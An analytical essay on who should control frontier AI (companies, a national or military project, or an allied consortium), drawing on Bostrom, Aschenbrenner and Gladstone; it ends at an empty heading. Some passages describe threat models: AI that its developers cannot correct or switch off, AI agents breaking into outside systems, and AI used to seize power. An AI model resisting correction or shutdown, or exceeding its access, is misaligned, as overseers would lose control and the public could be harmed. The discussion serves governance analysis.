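# Who should control a frontier AI project: companies, a military body or an allied consortium

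## What is being decided, and who controls frontier AI now

A frontier AI project is an organisation, or a group of organisations under one authority, that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training takes vast amounts of calculation, done on specialised chips in data centres (the chips, the data centres and the calculation they supply are all called compute). It produces a set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. At the end of 2026, a few American companies run the leading projects, and the federal government oversees them mostly through voluntary agreements. Executives, officials and researchers disagree about whether this should continue, and they propose three main options. Companies could keep the work, under government rules. One state could run it as a national project, perhaps under its military. Or a group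 of allied states could own and govern a project together.

The choice of who controls frontier AI matters more if AI becomes much more capable than it is today, and much of the argument assumes that it will. Many participants expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do, though authors define it differently. They then expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Superintelligence could follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over AI research, a feedback process known as an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is most worried about a version in which a model builds its successor with no human taking part or understanding the result. He thinks this does not exist yet but could soon, according to Portfolio's *Állami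 szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026).

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order gives the new term the definition that US law already uses for AI, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, so an official "super intelligence" policy covers ordinary present-day systems. Some companies have also adopted the term. Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and then SpaceXAI, is now SpaceXSI, according to 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026).

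### Ownership, control and oversight

Control of frontier AI has started to differ from control of most businesses, where the owners appoint the decision-makers and regulators watch from outside.

Ownership is legal title to a company and a claim on its profits. The US government, for example, owns part of the chip maker Intel, but Intel's managers still run it. In June 2026, Trump showed interest in similar public stakes in the leading AI companies, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

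Control is the power to decide what a project trains, when it releases a model, and who may use the model and for what. A government can have some of this power without owning shares. In 2026 US officials directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for the public, because they believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. According to The Cairo Review, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services had reportedly alerted the officials. The Review says the labs, cloud companies, intelligence agencies and White House more or less improvised the decision among themselves.

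Oversight is the right to inspect and object, but not to make the final decision. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day process through which companies can give federal evaluators access to a model before release, and it rejected any licensing system. The line between oversight and control is already blurred, though, because several AI executives reportedly now believe the government expects early access whether or not the order requires it.

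The Cairo Review concludes that the struggle over frontier AI is now about authority, above all who decides that a model is safe to release, and no longer about ownership. That seems right for release decisions but is less convincing for money, since shares still determine who collects the profits.

### Three options and the forms between them

Under the company option, private shareholders own the projects and managers make the decisions, within limits that a government sets and can enforce. A national project answers to one state, and counts as a military project if it is in the defence department's chain of command. An allied consortium belongs to several states. One precedent is Intelsat, founded in 1964, which ran a global satellite network that its member states owned jointly, with votes tied to investment.

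No allied consortium exists for frontier AI. The nearest thing among governments is Pax Silica, a group of countries concerned with the AI supply chain. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the United States inaugurated it on 12 December 2025 with representatives of eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, describes a reliable supply chain as necessary for the members' shared economic security. Pax Silica does not train models, and its members have no shares in a company that does.

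The number of frontier AI projects is a separate question from who runs them. Centralisation means reducing the number of projects allowed to train frontier models to one. A government could do this by granting a private company a monopoly, but starting a national project would not be centralisation if companies were still free to compete with it.

These options overlap in practice. A privately owned company can work largely to state orders, an arrangement often called soft nationalisation. The state directs the firm through contracts, licences, export rules or emergency directions without buying it. The Cairo Review outlines how the United States might reach this arrangement in stages. The government would first require model evaluations, incident reports and disclosure of large computing clusters. It would then claim a say over risky deployments and over who may use a model. The third stage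 would add classified development work and state priority on chips and power. Outright seizure would be a last resort if the earlier stages failed or a crisis came.

Parts of the later stages already exist. In May 2026 the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the agreements among the president's achievements. The eight companies are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the department's release, which Soldier Systems' *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reproduces. Anthropic, then in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, is not among them. Under these agreements the military is a customer with privileged access, and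 the companies still own their models.

A consortium could be just as mixed. The member states might own the data centres and the weights and hire an existing company to do the training. The same engineers could then be doing much the same work as before, but different people would be able to tell them to stop.

### The dangers

People who want to change the present arrangement, and many who want to keep it, have three dangers in mind.

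The first is loss of control to the AI itself. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and if it is capable enough, they may be unable to correct it or switch it off. The developers' good intentions do not prevent this. According to Portfolio, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, warned in a joint statement of 30 November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human direction if it far exceeded human understanding.

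Outsiders might also misuse a system, through ordinary access or by stealing its weights. Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because it is good at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it to selected companies and organisations responsible for critical software. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency cited new discoveries by AI developers as a reason to replace some of the encryption now in use. The White House added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

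Finally, whoever lawfully holds the system might use it to seize power. A chief executive, a general or a head of government who wants to rule without consent has always needed soldiers, officials and staff to cooperate, and some of them refuse. A sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs, and would not refuse if its controller had trained it to obey.

Solving one of these problems can worsen another. A single well-guarded project has no domestic rival to race and gives thieves fewer targets, but it also leaves no domestic competitor to check the power of whoever controls it. Altman and Brockman want to preserve competition between companies and between nations, partly because they see it as a counterweight to concentrated power, but competition also makes cautious companies afraid of falling behind.

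### The arrangement at the end of 2026

The main American developers of frontier AI are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI, and Nvidia designs the chips that most of them depend on. At the start of December, the newest frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Company managers decide what to train and when to release it, and federal limits on those decisions consist mostly of promises by the companies.

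The main promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) prints most of its text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

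1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees to it that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
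4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that repairs happen.

All four layers leave final control with the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common, government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, and no public body gains the power to halt a training run or block a release. Trump described the arrangement accurately when he told reporters that the companies were "going to police themselves" (Goel, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'*). He also called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, and its text states only that it may make sense to write these steps into law as the technology develops.

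President Joe Biden obtained similar voluntary pledges in 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The firm also notes that, outside the Accord, several states require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents by law, Illinois requires safety audits, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover much of the same ground. Under the Accord, the companies meet regularly to set standards, which creates an antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

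On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to follow up the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the War Department's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The body has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Any compulsion would have to come from the existing powers of its members' agencies or from new law.

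The Force has 120 days to report to the president on AI's risks and opportunities and to recommend how to oversee the technology. Accounts differ on the deadline. Counting from the announcement gives 1 February 2027, but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from 15 October, when the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which gives 12 February. At that meeting, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took responsibility for the Accord, and Michael for a system through which companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Members did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later, according to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton described the government as "the cop on the beat" and cited a recent Anthropic incident in explaining why the Force was considering mandatory incident reports. Even if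 reporting became mandatory, companies would still decide whether to train or release a model.

On 3 December members of the Force met the six signatories and set some dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also lists roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity as due that day. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and their board committees are to have met to review compliance. The News International calls these firm deadlines, which the original Accord lacked. But in the White House's wording, as CNA quotes it, the companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the end of January. Neither account mentions a penalty for missing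 a date.

Some of the companies' leaders now want more than this. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei argued that only law can secure general compliance, because a single company can break a voluntary agreement. He proposed compulsory risk assessments (even for models used only internally), independent audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. A public authority could block any model that exceeded certain capability thresholds and lacked adequate safety guarantees, without having to identify an imminent threat. He also suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Altman and Brockman, writing the same day, asked for common standards so that careful companies would not lose ground to careless ones. All these proposals would leave companies in charge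 of training, but Amodei's would give the state a real share of control.

### The tests

Four questions bear on whether an option would be desirable:

- Which controller would be least willing to train or release a system that might cause a catastrophe?
- Under which arrangement would it be hardest for a person or a small group to use AI to seize power?
- Who would receive the wealth that the system produces, and who could cut others off from it?
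- How would China respond, and how well would the project protect its weights from theft?

An option also has to be achievable, which raises two more:

- Can a government take over a working AI company without destroying what made it worth taking?
- Can allied states turn their place in the chip supply chain, where one or a few firms perform some of the essential steps, into shares and votes in a frontier project?

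## The case for companies under government rules

Companies already build frontier AI, so leaving the work with them requires fewer new institutions than either alternative. Supporters would add limits that a government can enforce, which the White House Accord lacks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He describes it as basically the status quo with several improvements, and offers it for comparison with other plans without claiming much confidence that it is best. The model is meant for AGI capable enough to change the whole economy, the labour market and national security, in the years before full superintelligence. After that, he expects people to need new institutions.

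### Open global investment

In Bostrom's model, one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by their home country, and people and governments anywhere can buy shares in them. His example is a single American firm, AGI Corp. Anyone could buy its ordinary shares, which would carry one vote each. Shares with ten votes might go only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and shares with a thousand votes to founders and other key parties. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps with a cap of 20 per cent for any one country.

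Bostrom wants foreigners to own shares partly because a US national project would shut out the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. He also argues that a rival government that owned part of the leading company would gain from its success, and so would have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. He expects the effect to be small for now, because rivals would still fear that the United States might refuse to sell them the best systems. The effect could grow if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

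AGI Corp would also need stronger governance than a typical large firm. Its board might meet more often and have its own resources for internal oversight, and charities whose mission is to benefit humanity would ideally hold a significant portion of the shares. It could be a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

Anthropic now has several of these features. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. It is a public benefit corporation, and its board has a safety and risk committee, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. An independent trust elects and removes most of the directors. The trust's special share pays it no profits, and the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

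But Anthropic also shows how little control shareholders may get. An entity run by the seven founders holds one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the company issues more ordinary shares, the founders' share gains votes to keep its majority, Libnanews notes. A foreign state could therefore buy every ordinary share and still be outvoted on those matters. The founders want to protect the company's mission from investors, and the prospectus warns that decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. This arrangement may make Anthropic more cautious, but it defeats Bostrom's hope that wide ownership would spread control as well as profit. The thousand-vote shares in his own example could have the same result.

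Shareholders with full voting rights would still have little say in an emergency. They elect directors and vote on proposals, usually once a year, while managers decide from day to day whether to continue a training run. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the paper worried that the people who direct a company can use it for themselves even when many others own shares. The builders of a superintelligence might make it favour them over everyone else, including their own investors. Bostrom replied that government officials, university department heads and charity executives misuse their positions too, and that the commenter would need some reason to think companies are worse. That is a fair defence of companies when the alternative is a national project, but it does not show that foreign shareholders would have real influence over AGI Corp.

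### Protection against seizure

Foreign investors have to believe that the American government will not take the company as soon as it becomes valuable. In Bostrom's model, the government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through overseas firms, as oil and mining companies do when they work in unstable countries. It could also put data centres abroad, so that a seizure at home would not capture everything.

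His most unusual suggestion is a remote switch that foreign governments would control together. Each country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for example, six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop the machines.

The US Constitution already gives investors some protection. The Fifth Amendment requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can sue under it. But the amendment lets the government take property if it pays, so it protects investors' money better than their control. Payment can also come very late. Bostrom recalls that the US military seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77, and that the Supreme Court awarded compensation in 1980. He uses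 the case to show that treaties are fragile, but it also counts against relying on the courts to protect an AI company during an intelligence explosion.

Bostrom acknowledges that the state has many other ways to take effective control. For example, the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first. He thinks AGI companies may be more exposed to state control than arms makers, because they would have enormous profits and few employees, and the public might blame them for job losses.

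American politics in 2026 moved away from the promises Bostrom wants. The government's temporary restriction on Fable 5 also covered Mythos, and OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* describes how Senator Bernie Sanders shares Trump's interest in public stakes in AI companies. A voluntary sale of shares to the government would fit Bostrom's model, but Sanders's plan for the public to take half of each large AI company would fit it much less well. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with stakes, export controls and security vetoes, and that in this sense it has already begun.

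The proposed defences against seizure have drawbacks. Keeping copies of a model in several countries gives thieves more places to steal it from, and no American government is likely to let foreign states switch off machines that its military depends on. A company that can resist confiscation may also be able to resist a legitimate order to stop. Political protection looks more promising. If pension funds, officials and wealthy families own shares, many influential people would lose money in a seizure, so they would have reason to oppose it.

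All of this assumes a host country with strong courts and property rights. A commenter pointed out that China, the next most likely home of a leading company, offers investors much less protection. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version would count as open global investment only if investors had reasonably reliable protection. He thinks weak property rights make that version less likely to come about but no less desirable.

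### Rules that can keep pace

The host government would keep the power to ban a product, halt the development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, and vet staff to prevent espionage. Other countries would regulate how companies sold AI within their own borders. Ideally, states would also agree on basic international safeguards.

Bostrom wrote that this model gives both the company and the government a veto, in reply to a forum commenter who thought it let companies do as they liked. The company can refuse to develop or release a system it considers too risky, and the government can forbid one the company wants to release. In a government-run project, only the government has to approve. He did not claim that this solves the problem of an AI that tries to take over on its own initiative, which he thinks every option shares. The government's veto also offers less protection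 if the government is as eager as the company to go ahead.

Regulation may be too slow. Asad Ramzanali told a Senate committee in July 2026 that current cybersecurity rules no longer matched the threat, citing the episode in which OpenAI's model testing had affected the software platform Hugging Face. He asked for compulsory testing before companies deploy models (*Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) recommends that regulators concentrate on how the owners of AI behave, because the technology changes too fast for rules about its technical details. For example, a duty to let outsiders test each new model would still apply when the models changed, although somebody would still have to judge the results quickly.

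Bostrom agrees that ordinary rule-making would fail during a fast intelligence explosion. He compares the situation to a war, in which commanders must use their judgement because nobody can write regulations for each battle. His remedy is to bring the government much closer to the company. Senior officials and technical experts could meet its leaders regularly, government representatives could work inside it, or a permanent board could monitor what it does. A formal partnership between company and state would go further. These arrangements could allow faster decisions than a legislature could make, but they depend heavily on who holds the key positions. They also move towards soft nationalisation, which Bostrom accepts as one possible form of his model.

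### The Manhattan Project, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares his proposal with three precedents that others use as models for AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. CERN is the European physics laboratory that several states run together. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, is closest to his proposal because its members invested and received a return.

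He thinks a Manhattan Project for AGI would face more resistance from the companies' current managers and owners, and would need a lot of public money. It would also put the work inside the security services, where few outsiders could see it. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after becoming president. Companies would develop AGI in civilian society, with more transparency and under established laws on ownership and management.

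A CERN for AGI would spread influence among more countries, and other great powers might find it easier to accept. But it would have the same cost and political difficulties as a national project, and Bostrom doubts that it could move as fast as a company. Security would also be harder, because an AGI laboratory with staff from many countries would have to stop any of them from taking the model weights, whereas physicists at CERN have little reason to hide their results.

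An Intelsat for AGI would let states invest but would leave out private owners, whom Bostrom counts on to defend the project against seizure. States would also have to raise the money. But he sees advantages for countries outside the United States, which might consider an official partnership more legitimate than a foreign corporation and could probably negotiate better tax treatment for their share of the profits.

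Both kinds of international project would rest on agreements with the United States, which Bostrom considers weaker than property rights. Britain worked with the United States on the atomic bomb under written agreements that promised cooperation after the war. Congress cut Britain off in 1946 anyway, and Britain then had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Even if a treaty is ratified, American courts will apply a conflicting law that Congress passes later.

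His case is stronger if AGI could arrive within a few years, because governments may not have time to negotiate a treaty, build a new organisation and recruit enough people to compete with the existing companies. International bodies have often taken decades to gain real powers. The companies already have the staff, computers and investors, and governments could add international agreements later.

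This argument best supports the arrangement that exists now. Several features that would make Bostrom's model better than the status quo, such as treaty protection for investors and large shareholdings by rival powers, could also take years to negotiate. If AGI comes soon, today's companies will probably control it under whatever rules governments have managed to pass.

### One project or several

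Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or many. In the single-company version of his model, the government could license only AGI Corp and help it buy its competitors, which would centralise AGI development under private ownership. So the case for keeping several companies needs a separate argument.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson think that merging Western development into one project would probably be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, and their firmest conclusion is that nobody should feel confident that centralisation would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

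The usual argument for a single project is that competitors cut corners on safety to avoid falling behind. Hadshar and Davidson reply that regulation can limit this, and that teams inside one project may race each other too. Companies can also compete on safety. They have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

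That last condition is hard to meet. Customers notice when a model gives bad advice or leaks their data, but they can hardly judge whether it would resist being switched off. A company may also run a dangerous model internally before any customers use it. Scrutiny by other firms may work better. Amazon reportedly gave a warning about Fable 5, for example, though it is an investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor. The November 2026 proposals by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that they do not expect competition to be enough.

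Forethought's conclusion also depends on how likely it thinks each kind of disaster is. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, lower than many other researchers do. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still prefer a single project that could slow down. Forethought says it would also change its view if the government could secure one project against theft but not several, if regulation had little chance of restraining competition, or if someone designed a single project with convincing checks on its power.

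Hadshar and Davidson dispute the claim that centralisation will happen anyway, which some of its advocates give as a reason for governments to plan for it early. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two companies can split the market and both make money. One company might still pull far ahead once AI systems did its research. Governments could respond by requiring that company to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best.

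### Keeping the state out of ownership

Adam Thierer opposes all government ownership, including small stakes, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He believes that competition finds good ideas that officials would miss. In his view, a government with shares would start choosing which companies and technical approaches to support, and companies would then put their effort into pleasing politicians. He expects the United States to lose its lead over other countries if it gives up the private investment and experimentation that produced the lead.

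Thierer's other main concern is free expression. People increasingly get information from AI models, and a government that part-owned the companies could press them to change what their models say. Thierer notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. That case doesn't involve speech, but it shows that a government can use a limited stake to make an operating decision. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, shares the worry about state power over information and called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* adds that public stakes would give today's leading companies a lasting advantage in a young industry.

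Thierer would use broad taxes and generally applicable regulations to deal with AI's effects, but some of his evidence counts against regulation. In his R Street Institute essay, he cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and prices. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Jimmy Carter put in charge of reforming the board, concluded that the industry had captured it so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help consumers. Because the board regulated private airlines rather than owning them, its failure is a warning about companies under government rules. Thierer also objects to licensing and extensive reviews before release. He agrees with Bostrom on ownership, but he would probably resist the strong public veto that makes Bostrom's model safer than the present arrangement. His essay contains very little about catastrophic risks.

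Even people who trust regulation can have a reason to oppose public ownership. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that a government which profits from AI companies has a reason to remove regulations, suppress their competitors and tolerate the exploitation of workers and users. The article does not reject public stakes outright, but prefers other ways to share the benefits. A regulator whose government owns no shares has less to lose when it stops a release, but it still faces pressure because the wider economy may depend on AI. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, analysis by the St Louis Federal Reserve attributed about 38 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025 to AI-related spending, though some economists dispute the figure.

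### Military uses without a takeover

Opponents of nationalisation also deny that military importance requires state control. Armed forces depend on electricity, steel, computers and jet engines, but private companies make most of these and also sell them to civilians. The government keeps the last few steps secret, in which engineers turn ordinary components into a particular weapon. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state supervises so much of the supply chain. If a general AI model is more like electricity than nuclear weapons, the military can buy access to it and add its own data, tools and plans on secure networks. The Department of War's agreements with eight companies already follow this pattern.

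The state can control military suppliers closely without owning them. Bostrom gives the example of Lockheed Martin and Boeing, private companies whose military work depends on government orders. The government decides who receives security clearances, restricts what the companies may share with foreigners, places its own inspectors in their factories and can block foreign investors. The power to block investors would conflict with open global investment, however, because a company that the Pentagon treated like an arms maker could not easily accept Chinese shareholders with full voting rights.

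The comparison with electricity also fails if a model is dangerous without any military additions. A thief who copied the weights of Mythos, for example, would not have needed secret Pentagon data to find software vulnerabilities with it. The government would have to protect the weights of such a model at the company that trained it. It could leave the company in private hands and require military-grade security by law, but the requirement would have to take effect before the model was finished.

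## The case for a military or other national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could keep a superintelligence from foreign spies, and thinks no country should let a private company command one. He worked at OpenAI until the company fired him in 2024, allegedly for leaking information, after he had written an internal memo criticising its security. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that brought the idea of a government AGI project to a wide audience. He makes the main argument in *IV. The Project*.

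### Why Aschenbrenner wants the state in charge

Aschenbrenner starts with military power. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working nonstop, who would fit a century of military invention into less than ten years. Another essay in Situational Awareness uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let a country find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

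The comparison omits weapons production. The Gulf War coalition had already built its stealth aircraft and guided bombs, whereas a country ahead in AI would still need to turn designs into weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories, and that superhuman hacking might disable an opponent before any new hardware existed. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. If progress were slower, other countries would have more time to catch up, and the military case for a state project would be weaker.

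If AI is a weapon of this kind, anyone who steals the weights has the weapon. Aschenbrenner argues that a company cannot protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service that has made them its main target. Researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in rooms built for secret material and less freedom to leave. The data centres would need physical protection that only a government can provide. He considers security alone almost a sufficient reason for a government project. That goes too far, since a government can guard a company's data centre without directing its research.

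Aschenbrenner's argument about command is harder to answer with regulation. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the armed forces, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks a chief executive who had a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, a constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders restrain the state's power, and these checks have lasted for centuries. He notes that the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test, apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. But officers can protect the public by refusing orders only while the armed forces still need them.

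Like Bostrom, Aschenbrenner compares an intelligence explosion to a war, in which regulation would be too slow. Officials might see ambiguous signs that the next model was unsafe and learn in the same week that China had stolen the current one. They would have to decide quickly whether to delay training by three months. A single project could decide to use part of its lead for safety work, whereas competing companies would have to agree on a delay. Aschenbrenner thinks the government would make such decisions better than startups would, though he is not confident that it would make them well.

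Aschenbrenner expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and to form a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government. Their relationship with the Defense Department might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. He allows that the army might employ the researchers, but he does not expect it to. Congress would fund and oversee the project, the Senate would confirm key officials, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could sell civilian versions later, as Boeing did when it used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls the plan the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. That fairly describes the control the state would gain, but Aschenbrenner leaves open who would own the companies.

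### What has come true so far

Aschenbrenner put dates on many of his predictions, and the technical ones have been largely accurate. He expected AI to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 outscored PhD-level experts on advanced science questions. He also predicted a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI that hacked critical systems by itself, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Finally, he warned against dismissing China as a competitor. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders) reports that by August 2026 Chinese and open-source developers were only a few months behind the leading American companies.

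Aschenbrenner also predicted in 2024 that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports. This is difficult to check, because a gap of a few months between American and Chinese models is consistent both with China having stolen the methods and with skilled Chinese researchers learning from openly published models.

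The government project that Aschenbrenner predicted has not begun. He expected it to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028, so he could still be right. Officials have become more involved, in ways that resemble his forecast, through the "voluntary" White House Accord and the agreements on classified networks. But the leading companies have not merged. Kalash considers outright seizure unlikely in most democracies, and notes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. Futurism reports that Altman has said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that he did not think it very likely on the current trajectory.

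### The Commission's recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, made 32 recommendations in its November 2024 annual report. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to MeriTalk. The aim was to surpass anything China had created, The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive domains and outdoes the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a higher bar than doing most economically useful work.

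Despite the name, the proposal looked more like a very large procurement programme than an army laboratory. The Commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. It gave no detailed investment plan. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected that the Commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

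Two years later, companies still train the leading models. The closest federal programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' computers and data so that AI can speed up scientific research, but building AGI is not the mission's stated purpose.

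### Gladstone's design

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes in more detail how a national project might operate. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. The Harrises believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

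They would give the project to the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure, security and the control of nuclear materials. The intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command would support it. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they consulted, some of them government officials, thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day. The department would therefore supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while the companies did the technical work as partners.

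Money is another reason to keep the companies involved. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending, and a secure project would cost significantly more per year. Harris and Harris would let private investors profit from any models that the project could safely sell. If the companies merged, each one's share of the revenue might depend on its market value at the merger, though they admit that this could give the largest companies too much influence over their own regulator. Taxpayers would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund, and the project could carry over unspent money each year. This seems a realistic way to raise the money, but it would expose the project to the commercial pressure its supporters want to avoid.

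The chain of command matters most if the project succeeds, because a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Harris and Harris borrow ideas from the control of nuclear weapons. In some circumstances, commands have delegated authority to act quickly without waiting for the president. An AI project could likewise let cyber operators make a few narrowly defined decisions and reserve the rest for officials who answer to voters. Several people would have to approve each major decision independently, and someone would have to check that they were not acting under duress or foreign influence.

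Nuclear launch procedures can't be applied to AI unchanged, though, because a launch crew chooses little beyond where to aim and whether to fire, while a user can ask an AI for almost anything. Harris and Harris therefore want a way to validate instructions before they reach the most dangerous models, and nobody would be allowed to use a sufficiently persuasive model alone. They leave several of the hardest questions open, including how many people should approve a major decision and how to remove a leader who seems compromised.

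### Military and civilian projects

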